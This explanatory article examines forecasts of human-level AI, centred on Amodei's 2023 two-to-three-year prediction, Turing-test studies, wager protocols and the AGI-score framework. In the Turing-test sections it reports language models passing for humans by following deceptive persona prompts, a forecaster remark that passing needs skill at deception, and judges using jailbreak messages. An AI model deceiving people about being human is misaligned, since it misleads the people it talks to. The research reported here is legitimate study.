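# When AI reaches the ability of an educated person: how the standard chosen and decisions to slow down change the forecast

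## What was predicted in 2023, and what must a forecast of human-level AI specify?

A forecast of human-level artificial intelligence is an estimate of when machines will match people across a broad range of mental work. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters make such estimates, often using the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their dates can differ by decades. Some of that difference comes from disagreement about the technology, but a good deal of it arises because the forecasters are predicting different events.

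In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, on the Dwarkesh Podcast when he expected "something kind of human level". Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold, according to the transcript Patel published, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He chose the point at which someone who looks at the model and talks to it for an hour or so finds it "basically like a generally well educated human", and he thought this could happen in two or three years. A directory entry for the episode, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), gives 8 August as the release date, so the window runs from August 2025 to August 2026.

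He said the main thing that would stop it was a decision to slow down for safety, whether by a company, the whole industry, or a government that restricted the rate of progress. Judging only by money and logistics, he said, the industry was not far away at all. Earlier in the interview he had considered other obstacles, including shortages of training data and computing power, and said he wouldn't bet on either shortage.

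Amodei said that a model that comes across as an educated person for an hour might not yet threaten humanity's survival, and he suspected it would not. It might not be able to take over most AI research, partly because research calls for rarer skills, and it might not seriously change how the economy works, partly because firms take time to absorb new tools. Those thresholds could follow at various later times. He called what would happen after the first threshold murky, although a few minutes earlier he had guessed that all the thresholds he could think of would arrive within a few years of one another.

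### The parts of a forecast

This contrasts with two statements made in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought the field was there. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Without such a test, nobody can check the claims. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in Scientific American that same month, observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

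To be checkable, such a claim needs a standard, meaning a level of performance and a test that a system must pass before it counts as "human-level". In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) identifies at least three unstated choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A forecast that gives a date has to specify somewhat more than these three.

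A forecast of human-level AI must first specify the reference human, the person or group the AI is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" alone doesn't specify anyone in particular, since people differ so much in education, culture and available tools. Amodei chose a generally well-educated person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses nearly the same standard, a well-educated adult. Researchers at Google DeepMind used percentiles instead. In their scheme, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, a "competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at the 90th and an "exceptional" one at the 99th. Counting only skilled adults makes a large difference. Most adults have never drafted a contract, so a system could draft one better than half of all adults and still fall short of the "competent"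 level, which presumably requires it to outperform half of lawyers.

A forecast must also specify the range of tasks. Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Amodei wanted his educated conversationalist to hold up "across the board", but in the same interview he described how unevenly models were entering the human range. In 2023 he thought they might already be close to superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, but were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems. If a forecaster averages over tasks, such strengths can offset the weaknesses, giving an earlier date than if every task required adequate performance. The choice of tasks matters even more for physical work, which *A Definition of AGI* leaves out. A forecaster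 who counts it must also predict when capable robots will arrive.

Amodei's description of the test as "an hour or so" of talk leaves its strictness open. He did not say who does the talking, whether they stick to small talk or probe a subject they know well, or whether they are trying to catch the model out. Within seconds of the answer, Patel was calling it a Turing test for an educated person, after Alan Turing's proposal that a judge try to tell machine from human by conversation alone. In a follow-up interview in early 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel remembered the prediction as being about systems that are "hard to tell" apart from an educated person. That is a different test from the original, because a model that admits to being an AI and answers every question in two seconds may well resemble an educated person in what it understands, yet anybody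 could still tell the two apart. Patel added that he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, which is roughly what Amodei had declined to promise.

A forecast of human-level AI must specify how reliably the system has to perform, because abilities tend to develop gradually. Amodei described how, as models learn to add, the probability they give to the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand long before they actually produce it. A forecaster has to decide how high that probability must be before the model counts as able to add. Judging conversation requires a similar decision. The model might fail for one absurd mistake in the fiftieth minute, or it might pass if most of the hours go well. Amodei left this open, and a strict reading of his test gives a later date than a lenient one.

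Some definitions also include cost. The largest surveys of AI researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which, according to Aguilera Briones, exists once unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that equals a good lawyer but costs ten times her salary to run could meet Amodei's standard, which doesn't include price, but would not meet the surveys' definition.

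Definitions can also shift within a single document. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task. In another place it is machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar. (Language models did most of the drafting of that report, and human researchers directed and checked it. People make the same slip.)

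Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition, even when nobody disputes the evidence. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, judging it under six approaches to defining the term. The claim held under a definition based on task performance and failed under three others. Under an economic definition, it could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing labour, and the sixth approach does not give yes-or-no answers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

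People can also give different dates while expecting the same events. Sarma and colleagues imagine an AI researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both might expect a sufficiently capable system to exist in some company's data centre in 2030, and employers to then need fifteen years to reorganise their work around it. Both predictions could then be right, although their dates are fifteen years apart. Different definitions don't explain all disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

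### Probabilities and conditions

Amodei's forecast, "could happen in two or three years", gives a timeframe but no probability. Later in the interview, while discussing his warnings about dangerous uses of AI, he said that the chance of being there in two or three years was not 100% and could be 50-50. He was talking about risks at that point, so the remark is at most a hint about how firmly he held the other forecast. The probability matters for judging him, because if an event doesn't happen, that counts much less against a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance than against one who gave it 95%.

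Forecasters usually report a median forecast, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance. For a group, it is the middle member's date. The median does not show how wide the uncertainty is, and it is not a date on which anyone expects the event to occur. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

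Finally, a forecast must state what it assumes about policy. Amodei's forecast was conditional, meaning that it applies only if a stated condition holds, in his case that nobody slows development down. An unconditional forecast already includes the chance of slowdowns, restrictions and other interruptions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching the standard by a certain date if there is no slowdown, a 20% chance if there is one, and a 25% chance that a slowdown happens. The unconditional chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. That date is therefore the forecaster's unconditional median, while the median conditional on no slowdown is somewhat earlier. Two people may therefore give different dates without disagreeing, if one date is conditional and the other is unconditional.

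Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If the condition fails, the forecast is void rather than right or wrong, so readers need to know what would count as the condition failing. Taken literally, Amodei's wording treats both a two-week pause at one company and a ten-year international ban as slowdowns, though only the ban would obviously excuse a missed date. He also called a slowdown the main reason the prediction might fail, which leaves room for other reasons.

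Even so, Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts of how the dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. An official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether her actions could change that chance.

### From training to release

A slowdown delays different things depending on the stage of a model's development at which it occurs. The most important decisions here concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability any developer has reached.

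Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Doing this well takes more understanding than it seems to. In 2023, Amodei gave the example of a story in which Mary puts an object in a room and Chuck takes it away while she isn't looking. To predict how a sentence about what Mary thinks will continue, a model has to keep track of what she knows and doesn't know.

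Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Some rewards are objective, such as those for solving a maths problem with a known answer, and others depend on people's judgements of what makes a good reply. In the 2026 interview Amodei described this as a second phase on top of pretraining. He said developers had started with simple tasks such as maths competitions, moved on to code, and were now adding many other kinds of task.

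After that, the developer can use the model inside the company, for instance to write the software for its successor. This is called internal deployment, and it may come months before a public release or happen without one. Outsiders can't try the model until it is released.

A company that halts pretraining or reinforcement learning delays the capability itself, whereas one that finishes the model and then withholds it delays only the public's knowledge of the capability. Sarma and colleagues date "capability existence" from the first time a system with the capability exists, probably within the company that built it, and they note that law, regulation or strategy may keep such a system out of wide use for some time. Restricting internal deployment does not change the model the company already has, but it can delay the next one to the extent that researchers would have used the first to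 build it.

Amodei didn't say whether the "someone" who talks to the model for an hour is a member of the public or an Anthropic employee with early access. When companies hold models back, the employee might have that conversation many months before a member of the public could.

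## Can an AI hold an hour's conversation as an educated person would?

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, each trying to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing left most of the details open. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted pass mark of 70% after five minutes comes from a separate prediction he made about machines around the year 2000.

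Turing's game is an imitation test, in which the machine has to pass for a human. In a competence test, the judge knows she is talking to a machine and wants to find out whether it has an educated person's knowledge and judgement. She might ask why the French Revolution turned violent, object to the answer, and see whether the reply addresses her objection or only rephrases the answer. Amodei's wording fits the competence test better, and the two tests can give opposite results.

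A model can fail an imitation test by being too able. If a judge asks for the capitals of all the countries in Africa and gets a faultless list, she will suspect a machine, even though the list shows that it knows more geography than most graduates. People can also fail imitation tests for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) mentions earlier research in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority, which doesn't mean they couldn't hold an educated conversation.

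A model can also pass an imitation test without showing much competence by playing a character the judge expects little from, as happened in the best-known recent study.

### Five minutes with a stranger

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, sometimes as the interrogator and sometimes as the human witness. The interrogator messaged a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human and gave a reason. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, so a typical interrogator had about four messages to identify the AI.

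Jones and Bergen tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa 3.1, each with two sets of instructions. In the minimal set, they told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In the persona set, they also asked it to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses a little slang, leaves off full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The character did not "have expansive world knowledge" and was not to pretend otherwise. They chose this persona because it did best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. They also delayed each message to imitate the time a person needs to read, think and type.

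For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given the minimal instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators judged the AI system to be the human.

| System | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
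| LLaMa 3.1, minimal instructions | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Guessing would give a rate of 50%, and Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its rate was not significantly below that. With the persona, both models passed, and interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. With minimal instructions, both models failed among the students, but their rates among the Prolific workers were not significantly different from 50%.

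So the successful contestant was posing as a teenager who doesn't know much, not as Amodei's well-educated adult. The interrogators weren't looking for an educated adult either, since they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness human for not knowing something they thought any AI would know. Jones and Bergen themselves say that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and does not measure intelligence directly.

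The researchers dispute the suggestion that the persona was a cheap trick. They argue that it hardly matters whether the credit goes to the model or to the people who wrote its instructions, because a developer could train a model to behave that way without instructions. They also argue that superficial habits could make a machine fail but not make it win, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with.

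This last argument looks weaker after the test that Segersven and Henttonen ran in Finnish in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the imitator. The judges gave a verdict after every question and based 58 of their 178 verdicts mainly on style, such as slang, grammar and typing errors. Of those 58, about 20 more were wrong than right. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but a model can easily produce it. Judges who expect machines to write tidily can therefore find a model that omits commas more human than a person who includes them.

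Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise the American study on other grounds. Its conversations were short, participants earned nothing for correct verdicts, and the same people served as interrogators and witnesses. They also find it worrying that only about three-quarters of verdicts were correct against ELIZA, a very simple program. Jones and Bergen found that many interrogators who mistook ELIZA for a human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, which explains the result but casts some doubt on their judgement.

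Rahimov and colleagues gave the same models an easy test and a harder one to see how much the setting matters. In the easy version, the participant chatted for two minutes with one partner, always an AI, for a flat fee of 50 cents. In the harder version, the participant had five minutes and two partners, one human and one AI, and the two humans worked together to identify the AI. They had to pass a short quiz on the instructions first, and each earned another 50 cents if the verdict was right. The models passed the easy test and failed the harder one. Because the two versions differed in so many ways, the result doesn't show how much the extra three minutes contributed.

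### The longest tests so far

At first sight, machines seem to do worse as conversations get longer. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes an online game with over 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, in which people who had been talking to a bot correctly said so 60% of the time. Rahimov and colleagues report on two other studies. In a WhatsApp experiment with sessions of about seven minutes, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine cases out of ten, and in a test with no time limit, interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time.

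But these studies used different models and set-ups, and the models in the longer tests were fairly old. GPT-4o lost 79% of its games against real people in under five minutes, so GPT-4 Turbo might have done badly even with a time limit. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) also provides some evidence against an effect of length. People read online group discussions and had to recognise the human ones, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge. However, they could only read the discussions, so they couldn't use the extra length to ask a follow-up question.

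The Finnish test comes closest to Amodei's hour-long conversation. Segersven and Henttonen set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Each participant judged one pair of respondents while also answering another judge's questions, so a good part of that time went on writing answers. The median judge asked five questions. The software showed both answers at the same time, and the model had instructions to match the length of the human's answer, which removed two of the easiest clues.

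Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that Finnish judges would identify the machine, partly because models train on much less Finnish than English. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that the humans got and had it write its own instructions rather than writing a persona for it, so a researcher's clever prompt can't explain the result.

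Still, 36 verdicts is a small sample. A rough calculation from the spread of the results shows that the judges' true accuracy could be about two in three. Since a model passes whenever the judges' accuracy does not differ significantly from chance, a small study is easier to pass than a large one.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had a judge question a current model continuously for an hour. In several recent studies, the judges held no conversation at all. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), for example, 1,920 people each gave a single verdict on written answers, some by humans and some by GPT-5. No one has published a long test with AI experts as judges either, although Jones and Bergen suggested longer tests, expert judges and payment for accuracy as the obvious next steps.

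If "talk" means speech, the evidence is less favourable to AI. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for systems that take in and produce speech, human judges classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly. A model whose voice sounds slightly wrong would fail an imitation test, but that flaw needn't count against it in a test of competence.

### Why length matters

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of avoiding a revealing error, one that would decide the judge's verdict, in any five minutes of conversation. An hour contains twelve such stretches. If the chances are independent, the model gets through the whole hour with probability 0.95¹², or about 54%. If its chance is 90% for each five minutes, the probability for the hour is 0.90¹², or about 28%.

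A five-minute test would barely distinguish these two models. In a hundred short conversations, the better one would slip about five times and the worse one about ten, a difference that could easily be luck. Yet the better one would get through a full hour nearly twice as often. To have a 90% chance of getting through the hour, a model would need about a 99.1% chance of getting through each five minutes, and a few hundred short conversations could not confirm that figure with much precision.

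The assumption of independence is certainly wrong, and the model's real chance of getting through the hour could be higher or lower than it implies. Judges differ in skill, which raises the chance. Suppose half of all judges never notice anything, and the model has a 90% chance of getting through each five minutes with the other half. The average for the first five minutes is still 95%, but the model now gets through the hour in 64% of conversations, because it always succeeds with the unobservant judges. However, errors may become more likely as the conversation goes on, because the model has said more that it could contradict, and a judge who noticed something odd in the tenth minute can come back to it in the thirtieth. If the chance is 95% for each five minutes of the first half-hour and 90% for each five minutes of the second, the model gets through the hour only 39% of the time.

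Real figures from the table can't replace these invented ones, because they don't measure the chance of avoiding a revealing error. GPT-4.5's 73% is the share of games in which interrogators chose it over a particular human, after one verdict at the end. A perfect imitator, which never made a revealing error, would score about 50% in a forced choice because the judges would be guessing. Raising 50% to the twelfth power would give it a 0.02% chance of getting through an hour without one, when by definition its chance is 100%. A forced choice also depends on the human, since a judge may choose correctly because the person said something delightful, even if the machine did nothing wrong.

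### What an hour would expose

At the pace of the American games, an hour's chat would run to more than a hundred messages. The teenager with five-word answers might get by for eight messages, but over a hundred the act would probably start to seem strange. The model would also have to keep the details of an invented life consistent. If it mentions a sister in the sixth minute, it has to remember her in the fiftieth, and her age has to fit with whatever it has since said about its parents.

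Short tests barely measure whether an AI can stay consistent through an hour's conversation. Segersven and Henttonen found that judges relied on consistency, or on anything else from earlier in the conversation, in only 9 of their 178 verdicts, and that it didn't help them. The conversations had about five questions each, which left little opportunity for inconsistency.

For a model, remembering the conversation is partly a matter of engineering. In the Finnish test, the software gave the model the earlier dialogue again with every new question. An hour's typing is short enough for a current model to have all of it available at once, but the model may still fail to use it. That would be a failure of competence as well as imitation, since an educated person who has conceded a point about the causes of a war will not normally rely on the opposite claim half an hour later.

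An hour's conversation would also test whether a model can correct its errors. In 2023 Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models sometimes made really dumb mistakes and lacked any broad ability to correct them. He also said that chatbots were designed to answer one or a few questions and had nothing like a long life of prior experience. He was describing that year's models, but his remarks capture quite well what an hour would test. A judge could object to a correct answer as well as to a wrong one. If the model apologises and changes its mind both times, it has shown only that it gives way. An educated person would be expected to hold her ground at least some of the time.

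A longer conversation also gives a specialist time to ask about more than the standard facts. Segersven and Henttonen describe a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model used climbing slang fluently and got its facts right, but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This counts as a failure in a test of imitation. A climber testing for competence might well excuse it, and would mind much more if the model gave bad advice about ropes.

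Specialist questioners pose a separate problem because most educated people also fail their questions. A chemist who catches a model in an error about catalysts has shown that it falls short of a chemist. To learn whether it also falls short of a generally well-educated adult, she would have to ask a historian the same questions.

It isn't clear how much expertise in AI would help a judge. In the American study, neither self-rated knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who judged well. The interrogators who did best said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. In Finland, verdicts based on the known strengths and weaknesses of language models were right more often than wrong, but there were only 24 of them and the effect was of borderline statistical significance.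 The success of the American interrogators' tactics and the Finnish result suggest that a judge who knew how models fail, and had an hour to use that knowledge, would do better than the students did.

### Protocols for a stricter test

The most detailed plan for a long test comes from a bet. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet and will give the winnings to a charity the winner chooses.

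The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) call for three judges, three human comparators whom the judges don't know, and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials. The candidates may invent their life histories.

At the end, each judge decides whether each of the four candidates is a human or a machine, and may call all four human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three human candidates.

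Kurzweil could thus lose even if the judges thought his computer was human, as long as they rated the real people as more human. He has also interpreted the test strictly in public. He did not accept the 2014 claim that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a valid test "goes for hours, not just a few minutes", with a judge who is fairly sophisticated about what computers can and can't do.

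The forecasting website Metaculus sets a similar test in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that the judges and the human comparators all have an expert's understanding of current AI and how it fails, and "adversarial" means that they are all trying in good faith to expose the machine. The pass mark is lower than in the bet. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human comparators, so if there were five comparators, half the judges would have to rate it above just one of them.

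At the end of October 2025, the median forecast for this event was 10 May 2029, and the middle half of the distribution ran from November 2026 to October 2033. Two months earlier, Metaculus had shown a median of 10 March 2029, so the expected wait had not shortened. These forecasts predate the models released in 2026.

On the same site, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question about the bet itself, put Kurzweil's chances at 85% that October. This is surprisingly high next to the median of May 2029 for the other test, which implies only a little more than an even chance by the end of 2029. Different people answered the two questions, and the bet doesn't require judges who are experts on AI. The bet's rules also provide for a final session in 2029, whereas nobody is obliged to organise the test that Metaculus describes, so the date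 of a pass depends partly on when someone decides to hold the test.

Companies also have little reason to build an AI to take this test. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market on a similar test, quotes a description that lists "a high level of skill at deception" among the things an AI would need. One commenter there argues that nobody will train a model to lie that much, so Kurzweil could lose under the rules as written even if machines were clever enough by then. The persona results make this argument less convincing, since a page of instructions was enough for a five-minute conversation, though it might not be enough for two hours with experts.

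Forecasters have also considered a test closer to one of competence. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* quotes the rules of an older Metaculus question, in which three expert interviewers spend two hours putting identical exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans, and everyone may use the internet. This test wouldn't penalise the machine for knowing too much. But these students set a much higher standard than a generally well-educated person, and because everyone gets identical questions, an interviewer can't follow up on a weak answer, as people do in conversation.

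### The 2023 forecast in August 2026

Models met the conversational standard early if it is taken as an imitation test lasting a few minutes. GPT-4.5, prompted with a persona, passed such a test with lay judges by March 2025, about five months before the start of the period Amodei had forecast. The Finnish result of May 2026 suggests that models could also pass in a less favourable language and with a prompt they wrote themselves, though the sample was small.

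It is unknown whether any model could have passed for a human through an hour of determined questioning by August 2026. In late 2025, forecasters thought a model was unlikely to pass a two-hour version with experts by then. Their median date for that was almost three years later.

Amodei was probably describing something easier than that, at least for the machine. On a lenient reading, an ordinary person spends an hour talking to what they know is a model, without setting traps, and comes away thinking that it knew and understood about as much as an educated human would. The best models seem likely to have met this standard by August 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Judges in the American study took ignorance as a sign that they were talking to a human, which suggests that they already assumed a machine would know the answer, and few thought a quiz worth their time. But knowing answers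 is only part of being educated, and none of these studies measured judgement, consistency over an hour, or the ability to admit a mistake and keep to a sound view.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Judges, some of them specialists, would talk for an hour with a model and for an hour with an educated adult from outside the judge's field, and they would know which was which. Other people would rate the transcripts for understanding without knowing which ones involved the model. They would also note the minute of every serious error, so that measured figures could replace the assumed 95%. Researchers could run this test on the models of August 2026 for as long as the developers keep them available.

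## Does an AI that converses well have the full range of an educated adult's abilities?

When an educated person converses well for an hour, the listener can safely assume she has many other abilities. She can probably read a map, recognise a friend's voice on the telephone and remember the conversation a week later. Such assumptions are much riskier with an AI, which could converse well for an hour and have no memory of it the next day.

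To apply Amodei's phrase "across the board", we need to know what an educated adult can do besides talk. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, gives the most detailed answer. Hendrycks and colleagues list the abilities they expect of a well-educated adult and give a test for each, so anyone can check a model against the list.

### The ten domains

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many tests and finding which scores rise and fall together, a technique called factor analysis. If people who are good at remembering words also tend to be good at remembering digits, but are only slightly better than others at rotating shapes mentally, then remembering lists and picturing shapes are probably separate abilities. The theory has general intelligence at the top,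 a set of broad abilities beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it at least loosely.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each of which makes up 10% of an overall "AGI score". They weighted the domains equally to reward breadth and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. The table shows a typical task in each domain and how many of its ten percentage points OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned.

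| Domain | Typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
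| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after two days of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

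An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, and some later work uses that figure.

The framework uses several kinds of test. A model earns full marks for science by getting the top grade in two of the Advanced Placement subjects, which American pupils take for university credit. Other items require a set score on a published benchmark, such as a rate of invented answers below 5% on a set of short factual questions. Some items need a human tester, who might play a drum rhythm and ask the model to continue it. The framework describes the tasks without fixing the questions. Testers can therefore use the best questions available at the time, but two testers may arrive at different totals.

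GPT-5 lost 43 points, and a typed conversation would expose few of the weaknesses behind them. It lost 23 of those points in vision, hearing, speed, and working memory for sounds and images. Another ten were for long-term memory storage, which matters only after the conversation ends. Of the remaining ten, a judge would most easily notice the four lost for inventing facts. One suggested question asks for the key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, which never happened, so a model that describes a strategy fails.

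The website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's 57% describes a model from August 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may score well above it. A model with no long-term memory storage cannot score more than 90%, however good it is at everything else.

### How to average the scores

Suppose a model scores 100% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean of its ten scores is 90%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

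Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one domain make up for total failure in another. He uses a family of averages instead:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, and p controls how far a strong domain can compensate for a weak one. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter. As p falls further, the result approaches the score of the weakest domain. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The model with nine perfect domains and no memory storage scores about 36% on this measure.

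He applied these rules to the published scores, using the earlier total for GPT-5.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, not 16%. Fourati replaced each zero with a tiny constant to avoid this result, and the 16% corresponds to a constant of one millionth of full marks. With one billionth, the result would be about 8%, so the figure depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. His combined measure is less sensitive to that choice, since it would fall only from 24% to about 22% with a true zero.

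The rules also give very different results when a model begins to improve in its weakest domain. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% for memory storage and was otherwise unchanged. With the current domain scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from zero to 54%. Someone following the geometric mean would see no progress for years and then a large jump.

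Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-5's score of 24% on his measure is closer to those results than 58% is. This is weak support, because the puzzles test only one kind of reasoning and a harder or easier set would have given a different percentage. When he applied the same measure to 17 common benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, but none of those benchmarks tested memory from one session to the next. Fourati warns that such a percentage cannot measure progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

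A strict average also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati took geometric means within each domain, GPT-5's hearing score fell from 60% to nearly zero, because the model failed the small items on rhythm, music and the sounds of words. He concludes that the published domain scores are inflated. The result is also a reason to doubt strict averaging, since a well-educated historian who has been deaf from birth would score zero for hearing and therefore zero overall.

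Memory seems different. A historian who forgot every conversation and document within a day could still converse brilliantly for an hour, but she could hardly go on working as a historian. Distinguishing the two cases requires a judgement about which abilities are essential, and that judgement can't come from an averaging formula. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They say an AI that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

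### Tests designed for people

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as Charles Spearman observed in 1904. In a typical set of tests, one common factor accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. If AI systems' abilities were correlated in the same way, good conversation would be evidence of other abilities.

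Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor by treating language models as test-takers. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five core tests, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. For those models, one factor explained 90% of the variation.

Strong correlations between models' test scores are not good evidence that models have more general intelligence than people do. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which alone would produce strong correlations in a sample spread over several years. As Krakauer points out, the models also learn from much the same internet text, and their developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. The five core tests also consist of written questions, so they can't show whether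 a model that knows a lot of science can follow a tune or remember a face from the day before, which are the domains where GPT-5 did badly.

The factor may have weakened. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, after developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The second figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical conclusion. If the change is real, a model's skill in one area now predicts its skill in others less well than it did in 2023.

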